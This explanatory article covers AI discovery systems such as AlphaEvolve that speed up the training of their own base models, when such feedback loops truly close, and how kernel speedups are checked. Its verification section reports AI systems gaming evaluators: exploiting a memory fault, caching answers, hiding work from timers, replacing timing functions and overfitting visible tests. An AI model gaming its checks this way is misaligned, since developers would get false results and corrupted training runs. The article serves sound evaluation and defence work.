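# AI discovery systems that speed up the training of their own underlying models

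## What makes a loop between a discovery system and its model closed

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms, using Google's Gemini language models to write the candidates it tries. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system's discoveries have made several of Google's computing processes more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on.

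In a discovery system, a language model, called the base model, proposes code, and an automatic test determines which proposals are kept. Everything the base model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the harness as everything that turns a bare model into an agent: prompts, tools, memory, the code that coordinates them and the rules for stopping. Both people and the agent can read and edit the harness directly, but changing the weights takes more training.

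The automatic test is the evaluator. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the system's white paper, describes it as a function that takes a proposed solution and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers for better solutions. In each cycle of the search, the harness draws an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration and builds a prompt from them. The base model proposes an edit to the program. The harness applies the edit, the evaluator runs and scores the result, and the new program goes into the database with its score, where it can be used in later prompts. A search may need thousands of proposals.

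A training run, the full process of training a large language model, consists mostly of matrix multiplications on specialised chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one computationally heavy operation on the chip. A training run calls its main kernels over and over, so making one of them modestly faster shortens the whole run.

Effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for efficiency, puts savings of this sort on a common scale. If a speedup cuts a run's training time by a fraction *s*, the original training time is now enough for work that used to take 1/(1 − *s*) times as long. Halving training time (*s* = 0.5) therefore doubles effective compute. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time multiplies it by about 1.01.

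### The four links

Four things have to happen, in this order, before a discovery comes back to the system that made it:

1. The discovery system finds a speedup.
2. Engineers check the speedup and deploy it in the code that trains models.
3. A developer trains a model with that code.
4. That model powers the next search.

The loop is closed if all four steps happen. If the discovery improves some other model instead, the loop is open, because the discovery system's own model doesn't benefit. A generation is one pass around a closed loop, from one base model to the next.

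To show that the loop closed, a report must show that a particular later model, trained with the speedup, was used in the same discovery system. People most often take this last link for granted, whereas a faster kernel's running time can be measured and its deployment announced. The model that found the speedup cannot benefit from it, since its training is already over. Novikov and colleagues are careful on this point and write that AlphaEvolve improves the efficiency of "(future versions of) its base LLMs". Their searches ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and their account of the faster kernel ends with its deployment in Gemini's training. They call the gains so far "moderate" and say that feedback takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

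The loop has very likely closed. AlphaEvolve can work with whatever language model its operators give it, Google keeps training new Gemini models, and the version of AlphaEvolve that Google put on general sale in July 2026 still runs on Gemini (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). A Gemini model trained with the faster process has therefore probably written proposals for AlphaEvolve. This is an inference from how Google works, and it doesn't show which model it was or how much better its proposals were.

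A closed loop can also pass on almost no improvement. A developer who saves 1% of a training run may use the saving for more training, which should give a slightly better model, or may simply finish a little earlier with the same model. In the second case, the next search gets its base model sooner, but the model is no better. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a whole AI research and development operation, with one term for the delay before an improvement in capability raises research productivity, and another for the possibility that only part of the potential gain survives evaluating, training and deploying a successor.

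### Loops that stay open

The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models). The system doubled the model's training speed and improved its quality, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius add that the search took three weeks and went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs, some of which changed the model's architecture in ways the Klarna team thought no engineer would have tried. The speedup is a factor of 2 in effective compute, compared with 1.01 for Gemini. But Klarna's transformer does not write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so the loop is open, and helping Klarna did not make AlphaEvolve better at searching. The loop is also open for Schrödinger, a molecular simulation software company that used AlphaEvolve to train its models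 of atomic forces about four times as fast.

Substrate, a chip manufacturing company, sped up its simulations with AlphaEvolve, and its chief executive, James Proud, saw in the result the potential of such models to "design their future selves". That loop would close only if Substrate's faster simulations led to better chips and those chips trained a later Gemini. Google has a shorter route, because its engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve in designing the company's next generation of chips.

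Autoresearch looks more like self-improvement, but its loop is also open. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released it in March 2026. According to Karpathy's post, reproduced on Garry's List, the set-up has three files: one that never changes, one with plain-text instructions that the human edits, and one with the training code, which the agent edits. The agent changes the code, trains a small language model with it for five minutes, and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improves and drops it otherwise, then tries another. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster.

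Kahn notes that the agent was adjusting a much smaller and less sophisticated model than the one that powered it. The loop was not closed, because nobody would use the small model to run the next round of research. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to adopt the method anyway, with groups of agents tuning small models and the most promising ideas being tried on larger and larger ones. The loop would close if those ideas were used to train the model that runs the agents, even if the agents' own code stayed the same. Whether a loop is closed therefore depends on whether the discovery improves the training of the system's own model. AlphaEvolve can close the loop when it works on the kernels of Gemini, which powers it, but not when the same program works on Klarna's transformer.

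Some systems feed their discoveries back into themselves without anyone retraining a model. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improving agents by whether they edit their harness and whether they edit the model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine, Meta-Harness and Hyperagents edit only the harness, while autoresearch edits neither. A system that rewrites its harness may well search better, but its base model stays the same. This is a real loop but a different one, because it involves no training run and so cannot make training cheaper.

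SIA, a system built by Hebbar and colleagues, edits both, but editing weights does not establish that the loop is closed. SIA retrains gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, to improve its performance on a given task, using task scores as the training signal. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chooses the updates and stays unchanged. No step searches for a more efficient way to train either model.

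### Closure is not autonomy

The four links do not specify how much of the work people do. In the white paper's diagram of AlphaEvolve, the human defines "What?" and the system works out "How?". The user chooses the problem, supplies a working first program, which can be crude, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes the evaluator. The experts followed in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions, because many of these details emerged only during experiments. People are also involved at the end of the process. Dmitrii Batkovich, a director of engineering at the software company JetBrains, says of its use of AlphaEvolve that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

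Whether a loop is closed does not depend on autonomy, so a loop with people at all these points can still be closed. If engineers at Google pick a kernel, write the test, approve the result, train the next Gemini with it and then plug that Gemini into AlphaEvolve, all four links are complete. Autoresearch can run all night with nobody watching, but its loop is not closed because nothing it finds reaches its own base model. Autonomy may well affect how fast a closed loop turns, since every human approval takes time.

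The research literature often uses "closed loop" to mean autonomy, so the two are easy to confuse. The broadest survey of the field, published by Chen and colleagues in July 2026, uses it that way. It sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes, one of which is what the system improves. On that axis, 393 papers cover improvement during use, such as revising answers or rewriting a harness; 340 cover training with data or rewards that the system generates itself; 318 cover improving the evaluator; and 139 cover automating AI research, which is where AlphaEvolve belongs. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

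The other axis is who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal judges the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In what the survey calls a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the human-on-the-loop group, and Chen and colleagues find few closed-loop papers in any category. Their counts are approximate because they sorted papers mainly by keywords in titles and abstracts, and they omit work that companies do not publish, but the gap between the groups is wide enough that such errors would not erase it.

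Chen and colleagues call AlphaEvolve "the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development", but their axes do not cover whether an improvement returns to the system that found it. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini and its work for Klarna would fall in the same cell because both are automated research with an automatic score and people in charge of deployment. Distinguishing them also requires knowing which model the discovery helped to train.

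### What made the next system better?

If all four links hold and the next AlphaEvolve finds better algorithms than the last, the earlier speedup may have helped by allowing more training and so a better base model. But the base model would also have improved without AlphaEvolve, through what is called independent progress, because Google buys chips, gathers data and employs researchers with their own ideas. The harness may also have changed between versions, or the search may have had a larger budget. Chen and colleagues cite controlled studies in which a search's success depended heavily on its harness, for instance on whether the system used its budget for many shallow attempts or a few deep ones. They caution against crediting such gains to the model's ability to improve itself.

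Google's current models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that AI systems helping to build their successors were a major factor in the quality and quick succession of the Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the interview and reports that these systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug, which makes the loop much wider than one faster kernel would. According to *Google lo admite* (2026), from the Spanish outlet Qué!, Kavukcuoglu also credited Google's in-house chips and its heavy investment in AI. Both would count as independent progress, except for whatever part AI systems had in designing the chips.

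Research papers seldom settle the matter either. In another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later improvements in limited settings, but that nobody has yet shown reliable acceleration. Wen also argues that repeated optimisation does not by itself make improvement recursive.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 114 studies of self-improving systems and separated claims about the final product from claims about the process that made it. Twenty-six of the studies claimed a better procedure for making improvements, but only 4 of those compared an earlier and a later version of the procedure from identical starting points and with matched budgets. For AlphaEvolve, such a comparison would mean giving an old and a new version the same starting programs and the same amount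 of computation. If the new version won, Google would know that it searched better, but would still have to find out how much of its advantage came from the faster kernel and how much from other changes made to Gemini in the meantime.

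## How AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve found the faster Gemini kernel with the same method it uses on open problems in mathematics. Google's engineers wrote an evaluator that timed the kernel on real chips, and the system kept rewriting the code that decides how the kernel divides up its work. By May 2025, Google had put the new kernel into production. It was 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

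### One cycle of the search

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up on AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, compares the search to natural selection. The language model "mutates" programs that already score well, and the evaluator acts as the fitness function.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate one cycle with a program that trains a small network to classify images. AlphaEvolve may change the network's design and training settings. The program drawn from the database classifies 86.2% of images correctly, and the prompt also includes an earlier program that classified 79.6% correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.0 Pro responds with a diff, a set of edits that each give the exact lines to remove and their replacements. Here the diff replaces the network's three main blocks with six and switches to a different optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training.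 The evaluator then scores the edited program, and AlphaEvolve adds it to the database.

Users can add anything to the prompt that might help, such as equations or whole research papers. The language model can also write some of the instructions itself, and AlphaEvolve evolves those instructions in a separate database, much as it evolves programs. Gemini Flash answers quickly, so the system can try more ideas per hour, while Gemini Pro is slower but occasionally makes a better suggestion that advances the search.

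The evaluator can test programs in stages, starting with small or easy cases, to reject faulty ones before they use much computing time. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computation practical for a promising candidate, provided that many machines share the work. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor from 2023, could only handle programs that took at most 20 minutes to test on a single ordinary processor, and it went through millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve uses thousands and can run its tests on specialised chips. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) called the drop in the number of proposals remarkable and unexpected. For kernels, the test hardware matters just as much, because the surest way to learn how fast a kernel runs on a chip is to run it there.

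The database has to keep more than the top scorers, or the search would refine one good program and never reach a better one of a different design. AlphaEvolve combines two established methods to do this. MAP-Elites sorts programs by some property and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these properties. Island models split the population into groups that evolve mostly apart, so one early success cannot take over the whole population.

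### Why the size of a tile matters

Google builds Gemini on JAX, a library for numerical computing, and its engineers write custom kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX. One important Pallas kernel multiplies matrices in pieces called tiles, and AlphaEvolve's task was to choose the size of the tiles.

The reason for tiling is that an AI chip has a small amount of fast memory next to its arithmetic units and a lot of slower memory further away. Before the chip can multiply two numbers, it has to copy them into the fast memory, and the arithmetic units may stand idle during the copying.

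Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, A and B, gives a matrix C with 16 entries. Each entry is a sum of four products, so the ordinary method needs 64 multiplications. If the chip computes C one entry at a time, it copies a row of A and a column of B for each entry. That is 8 numbers per entry, or 128 numbers in total. If it computes C in 2 × 2 tiles instead, it copies two rows of A and two columns of B for each tile. That is 16 numbers per tile, or 64 numbers in total. With a single 4 × 4 tile, it copies each number in A and B only once, for a total of 32.

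| Tile size | Multiplications | Numbers copied | Numbers in fast memory at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 64 | 128 | 3 |
| 2 × 2 | 64 | 64 | 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 32 | 48 |

The last column counts one tile each of A, B and C. In general, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in *t* × *t* tiles requires copying 2*n*³/*t* numbers and holding 3*t*² at once. Larger tiles therefore reduce copying, as long as they fit in the fast memory. If the fast memory had room for 20 numbers, the 2 × 2 tile would be the best of the three.

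The best size also depends on the shape of the matrices. Four 4 × 4 tiles are needed to cover a 6 × 6 matrix, leaving 28 of their 64 places empty, whereas four 3 × 3 tiles cover it exactly. Tiles need not be square, so a tile size consists of three numbers, *M*, *N* and *P*. The kernel multiplies an *M* × *N* piece of A by an *N* × *P* piece of B to get an *M* × *P* piece of C.

The chip complicates the choice further. According to Novikov and colleagues, an engineer has to know, among other things, which shapes suit the chip's matrix unit, how much memory the chip has, how much of that memory neighbouring operations need, what extra operations the kernel includes, and how the compiler behaves.

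Engineers traditionally chose tile sizes in one of two ways. With autotuning, a program tries many tile sizes and keeps the fastest, but it has to start again whenever the input shapes change, which interrupts the researchers who are changing the model. The other way is to use a heuristic, a function that takes the input shapes and immediately returns a tile size. A good heuristic works for any shape, but writing one by hand requires a deep understanding of both the kernel and the chip, and Novikov and colleagues describe this as a major bottleneck.

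### The search for a better heuristic

AlphaEvolve searched for the code of a heuristic that chooses tile sizes, rather than for the individual tile sizes. This combines the advantages of both methods, since the search is automated but researchers don't have to repeat it every time they change a shape.

The team automatically collected realistic input shapes from the kernel's users and used half of them in the search. For each candidate heuristic, the evaluator measured how long the kernel took on these shapes when run on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's AI chips. The team held back the other half to test whether the heuristic also worked on other shapes, because a heuristic could do well in the search simply by storing a good tile size for each shape used there.

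AlphaEvolve was allowed to change only the kernel's tiling, so it could not speed up the kernel by changing what it computed. A bad heuristic would make the kernel slow, but the matrix product would still be right. Novikov and colleagues therefore describe the kernel as correct by construction, which removes one of the main worries about code optimised for speed by a machine.

The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the heuristic that Google's experts had designed. The experts' version is a strong baseline, since they had good reason to make it fast. But Novikov and colleagues don't report the number of shapes, the TPU generation, or separate results for the two halves of the data, so it is hard to judge how well the gain would carry over to other shapes or chips.

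Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, compared with the kernel's 23% improvement, because the kernel accounts for a small part of a training run. If the 23% is a reduction in running time, the kernel had been taking up about 4% of the total. If it is an increase in speed, the share was about 5%. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have saved only about 4% to 5%. Novikov and colleagues call the 1% reduction "corresponding", so it is unclear whether they measured it in a full training run or calculated it from the kernel's share.

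The search also saved engineers' time, replacing several months of dedicated engineering effort with days of automated experiments, according to the white paper. In the launch announcement, Novikov and colleagues wrote "weeks" instead of months, and neither text explains the difference. Both comparisons are between human effort and machine time, and people still had to set up the search. The white paper's acknowledgements name Yanislav Donchev as the leader of the kernel project and Richard Tanburn as a significant contributor, and two members of the AlphaEvolve team also worked on it.

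The engineering time saved may matter more in the long run than the 1% reduction in training time. A heuristic tuned for one chip may work poorly on the next, and one of the team's aims was to get fast kernels for new hardware sooner. If engineers can rerun the search in days, they can have a good heuristic ready earlier in each chip's life.

AlphaEvolve also discovered a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. The new tiling doesn't use this discovery and leaves the kernel's arithmetic unchanged. Davis doubts that the 48-multiplication method has much practical value, because it involves complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so by Davis's count the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for such matrices,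 more than the older method's 49.

### Scheduling, chip design and attention

The white paper describes three other engineering projects at Google. People often cite all four as evidence that AlphaEvolve improves itself, but the other three are much less connected to the training of Gemini.

An early version of AlphaEvolve worked on Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half of its processor capacity is free, so that capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the machines available for a job. Let *c* be the processor capacity that the job needs, as a share of what the machine has free, and let *m* be the same share for memory. The machine's score is then

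−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to the least when *c* and *m* are equal, so the job tends to go where it uses up both resources at the same rate. A machine on which the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4. One on which it would take 10% of the free processor capacity and 40% of the free memory scores −4.75.

The team tested this function in a simulator, on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it everywhere. Measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, showing that the function recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. In this respect, the evidence for the function is better than the evidence for the tiling heuristic. The function is also easier to inspect, because the white paper prints it in full but does not print the tiling heuristic. Google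 preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning for this task partly because engineers can read and debug such a short function.

Only some of the recovered capacity can go to Gemini, however, and Novikov and colleagues don't say how much. The function balances processor capacity and memory, whereas a large training run depends mainly on TPUs. It also makes room for more jobs without making any one training run more efficient. But the function had been in use for over a year by May 2025, and the first Gemini 2.0 model came out in December 2024, so a little of the recovered capacity may have helped to develop the models that powered AlphaEvolve's later searches, though no published evidence shows this.

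AlphaEvolve worked on an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit to reduce its area and power consumption. It found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. But according to the white paper, software tools used later in the design process caught the same improvement independently. The launch announcement mentions the edit but not these tools. The chip would presumably have been the same without AlphaEvolve, so the edit contributed little or nothing to the loop beyond showing that the system can work on circuits.

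The largest percentage gain was in FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the operation that lets a transformer relate each part of a text to the others. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers rarely change by hand, making the kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs 15% faster. Unlike changes to a tiling heuristic, these edits can change what the code computes, so the team compared every proposal with the original code on random inputs. Experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

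This speedup was for inference (running a finished model) on graphics processors (GPUs) rather than TPUs. It does not lower the cost of training Gemini. Faster inference could still help a discovery system, since every search calls a language model thousands of times, but only if the system's own base model used the faster kernel. Novikov and colleagues do not name the transformer they sped up.

### What Google has not published

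Novikov and colleagues write in the white paper's abstract that AlphaEvolve "accelerated the training of the LLM underpinning AlphaEvolve itself". Neither the paper nor Google's later posts identify the Gemini model that Google trained with the new heuristic. They also don't say whether that model later powered AlphaEvolve, or whether AlphaEvolve then found more than it had before. Google hasn't said when it deployed the heuristic, so release dates don't show which models could have benefited.

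Novikov and colleagues called the gains from this loop moderate and said the feedback took months. They also planned to improve AlphaEvolve's base model through distillation, which they called "a natural next step". Google could train the next Gemini to reproduce what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help, so that the new model would need less searching to find equally good answers. The researchers expected this to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too. Distillation would teach the model something directly, whereas the tiling heuristic only makes training faster.

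In June 2025, Davis called the savings at Google impressive but said he could not evaluate them, in part because "not enough information is given". He asked the team to publish how much human time and computation each success and failure had taken, and how many attempts with different settings. AlphaEvolve has many settings, and Davis pointed out that finding the right ones for a new problem may take a lot of experience and experimentation.

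He was thinking mainly of the mathematical results. The team had tried over 50 problems but published the statements of only the 13 on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known solution. His request applies at least as well to Gemini. The white paper describes four engineering projects, and AlphaEvolve found an improvement in each. If Google's engineers tried the system on twenty kernels and improved one, the 1% gain would be just as real, but we would expect far fewer such gains in future than if they had tried only one kernel and succeeded.

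At least one of Davis's criticisms is wrong. He found no sign that AlphaEvolve had written code in any language other than Python, but the circuit edit in the white paper was in Verilog, a language for describing hardware.

Outside users have since provided some of the numbers he wanted. In the announcement of AlphaEvolve's general release, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that the retailer Coolblue improved its demand forecasts by over 5% in 200 iterations, and that a laboratory at Old Dominion University used about 500 evaluations to search for models of biological ageing. Klarna's search was far longer, with nearly 6,000 candidates. Google chose to publish these success stories, so they show how much searching a good result can take but not how often a search fails. They also include little about the human effort, which took the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* many months.

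### AlphaEvolve in 2026

Google now uses AlphaEvolve much more widely, but it has not published a newer figure for Gemini's training. Google Cloud repeated the 23%, the 1% and the 0.7% when it offered the system to selected customers in a private preview. In their review of the first year, from May 2026, Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve has gone from pilot tests to "a core component of our infrastructure", and they list several new results:

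- It found better rules for deciding which data to discard from a full cache. This took two days, where earlier work had taken people months.
- It reduced the amount of extra data that Spanner, Google's distributed database, writes to storage by 20%.
- It suggested new strategies for compilers that cut the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%.

Like the savings from scheduling, these savings make Google's computing cheaper in general and may help Gemini a little. In the review, Novikov and colleagues also mention progress on the building blocks of neural networks and on generating synthetic data. Either could matter more to the loop, because it might improve a future Gemini directly. But they give no figures for this progress and don't say whether the Gemini team has used the results.

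Outside Google, Oak Ridge National Laboratory has used AlphaEvolve to optimise GPU kernels on its Frontier supercomputer. AlphaEvolve proposes a kernel, and the supercomputer compiles it, runs it and checks its numerical accuracy. Oak Ridge calls this evaluation "closed-loop" because the results go back into the search. The work resembles the tiling project, but these kernels are for scientific software, so making them faster doesn't speed up the training of AlphaEvolve's base model.

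The strongest new statement about hardware comes from Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, who says in the May 2026 review that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. This may be the circuit from the 2025 white paper, since both accounts describe a single proposal that went into a forthcoming chip, and Dean was one of the reviewers of the earlier work. But the white paper called that edit simple, and by 2026 Google's engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve in chip design, so they may well have found another. Google has not said which circuit Dean meant. If it was the one in the white paper, the design tools would have made the same improvement anyway, and if it was a new one, Google has yet to publish how much area or power it saves.

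## Checking a speedup before it enters a training run

A faster kernel helps the next base model only if it is faster in the training run and still computes correct results. If the speedup is a measurement error, the next model costs as much to train as before. A fast kernel that is slightly wrong is worse, because every training step uses its results and the errors end up in the new model's weights.

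The possible loss from a faulty speedup is much larger than the gain from a working one. Suppose a kernel saves 1% of a training run, as AlphaEvolve's did, but may contain a fault that is discovered only at the end and forces the developer to start again. The expected saving exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of such a fault is below 1 in 100. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that last weeks on many GPUs, in which a bug can silently corrupt the computation and be noticed only much later.

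Google avoided most of this danger by letting AlphaEvolve change only the kernel's tiling. Many other systems let a language model rewrite the whole kernel, so their evaluators must test for correctness as well as speed.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a discovery system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. The company claimed the system could produce kernels that run 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a standard library for building and training neural networks (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). It also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels.

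Outside users soon failed to reproduce Sakana's speedups. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025). Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle mistake in the code and pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results, which should have been a warning. Sakana then admitted that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluator, so some kernels were never really tested for correctness.

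*Kevin* (2025) describes a memory fault of this kind in KernelBench, the set of 250 kernel-writing tasks on which Sakana had tested its system. The evaluator ran the candidate right after the reference program, and the candidate's output could occupy memory that still held the reference program's correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the answer therefore passed. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's creators at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, reports that kernels that computed nothing also passed.

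The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported the exploit and also predicted that smarter systems would design better kernels, making their successors cheaper to train. Both the report and the prediction are right, but the prediction depends on catching such exploits.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana (2025) later tested a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. After they excluded 88 tasks that they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49. In one, the correct output was the same constant for every input, so a kernel could return that constant and appear 124 times as fast. In another, the reference program multiplied by a diagonal matrix inefficiently, which made a sensible kernel look 51 times as fast. Fake or trivial speedups clearly made up much of the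 original average, though the remaining tasks may also have offered less room for improvement.

Researchers now have to clean Sakana's archive before using it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) takes the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each task, checks whether it games the test, and moves on to the next fastest if it does.

### Other ways to get a false speedup

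Newer benchmarks have closed the loophole that Sakana's system used, but language models keep finding others. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 235 kernel problems from *SOL-ExecBench*, an Nvidia benchmark, and flagged 14.5% of its submissions as attempts to game the evaluator. Some kernels computed the answer during the correctness check, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Others moved the work to a separate GPU queue that the timer did not cover, or replaced the timing function. Nvidia's evaluator now gives every timed run fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses, checks that nothing has altered the timing functions, and has a language model read the submitted code.

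Timings can also be misleading when nobody is gaming them. Starting a kernel takes a GPU a few microseconds, and dozens of the original KernelBench tasks were so small that this start-up time could hide the difference between a good kernel and a naive one. KernelBench's creators enlarged these tasks, increasing the runtime of one from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Timings also vary from run to run, so *The FM Agent* (2025) increased the number of timed runs from 10 to 128 and untimed warm-up runs from 1 to 32.

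A simple calculation exposes the most extreme errors. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 GPU can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the usual precision. A kernel that does all this work needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, so any shorter measurement must be wrong. This test cannot detect a false speedup that stays within the hardware's limits.

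A correct measurement can still mislead if the baseline is slow. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that KernelBench compared new kernels with PyTorch running without TF32, a one-line setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent Nvidia GPUs. Under the original rules, the best of seven models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote kernels 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. With TF32 turned on and stricter correctness tests, the figure was 0.88, so the kernels were on average slower than the code they were meant to replace. The new baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems, and the new tests alone 11.6%.

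GPT-5.5 did achieve a real speedup of 1.63× on tasks that combine several operations, in a lower-precision format for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware by default. It did so without the chance to revise its code after seeing test results, which a discovery system would have given it.

The correctness test can be too loose. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, examined KernelBench's test of softmax, an operation that turns each row of a matrix into positive numbers that add up to 1. The test matrix has 393,216 columns, so a typical correct entry is about 0.0000025. But the test accepted errors of up to 0.0001, about 40 times that size. It passed a kernel that skipped half the entries and another that wrote every entry one place too far to the right.

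Finally, a kernel that runs faster on its own may not speed up the full program. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of the correct kernels GPT-5.5 wrote used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did. A training run with little memory to spare might then have to process less data at a time, which could cancel the gain. Training also runs each operation backwards to work out how to adjust the weights, and Lange and colleagues found these backward kernels much harder to speed up than forward ones. Benchmarks that test only forward kernels may therefore overstate how much a system can speed up training.

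### What raises the score in an evolutionary search

Even with a sound evaluator, a higher score does not show what the search has discovered. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 searches by four openly available systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Each search ran for 100 steps, and together they covered five language models and 16 tasks, 6 from mathematics and 10 from programming contests. A language model then sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine overlapping types. Its labels exactly matched a human's for 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits.

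The most common type of edit was tuning, which changes numbers in the program and leaves the algorithm alone. But the types most likely to raise the score were rarer:

| Type of edit | Odds ratio for a higher score | Number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an external library | 3.58 | 104 |
| Doing the same computation more efficiently | 1.61 | 464 |
| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1.55 | 1,075 |

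An odds ratio above 1 means edits of that type raised the score more often than other edits did. The figure for libraries is the least reliable, because it is based on few edits and the language model's labels for this type agreed poorly with the human's.

Much of the progress in the mathematical searches did not need a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a search and adjusted only their numerical settings with a standard tuning method, allowing 24 tests for each program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. In 15 cases they compared the tuned program with the best one from the full search, and in 13 of those the tuned program did at least as well. The searches also wasted effort, because about 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier.

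None of the tasks involved kernels, so these figures may not carry over. But choosing tile sizes is also partly tuning, and it would be useful to know how close an ordinary tuning program could have come to AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup. The answer wouldn't change the saving in Gemini's training, but if ordinary tuning would have found most of that speedup, we should expect less from putting a better base model into the search.

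The contest tasks show how a search can overfit its evaluator. The systems received one score during the search, and the researchers later rescored the systems' programs on private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points in the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its visible score had gone up.

### The checks in order

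Some checks take minutes and can run on every candidate, but others need a training run or an expert's time, so it makes sense to run the quick ones first and save the slow ones for the few kernels that survive. *KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026) applies the same approach within the search itself, rejecting broken kernels immediately and thoroughly timing only the promising ones. The system produced its kernels in up to 48% less time.

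If the search can change only settings that should not affect the result, such as tile size, no candidate can contain a logic error. This restriction adds no checking time per candidate, but it rules out replacing the algorithm, which was among the more productive types of edit in Pelleriti and colleagues' data. Two smaller risks remain. A different tile size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so the rounding, and the compiler may turn correct code into incorrect machine code. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, describes using AI models to hunt for such compiler bugs, some of them serious.

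Formal proof allows a wider search with similar protection. Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write kernels with machine-checked proofs for all 100 of KernelBench's simplest tasks. The proofs rule out mistakes such as the misplaced softmax entries, but many treat numbers as exact and so do not bound rounding errors.

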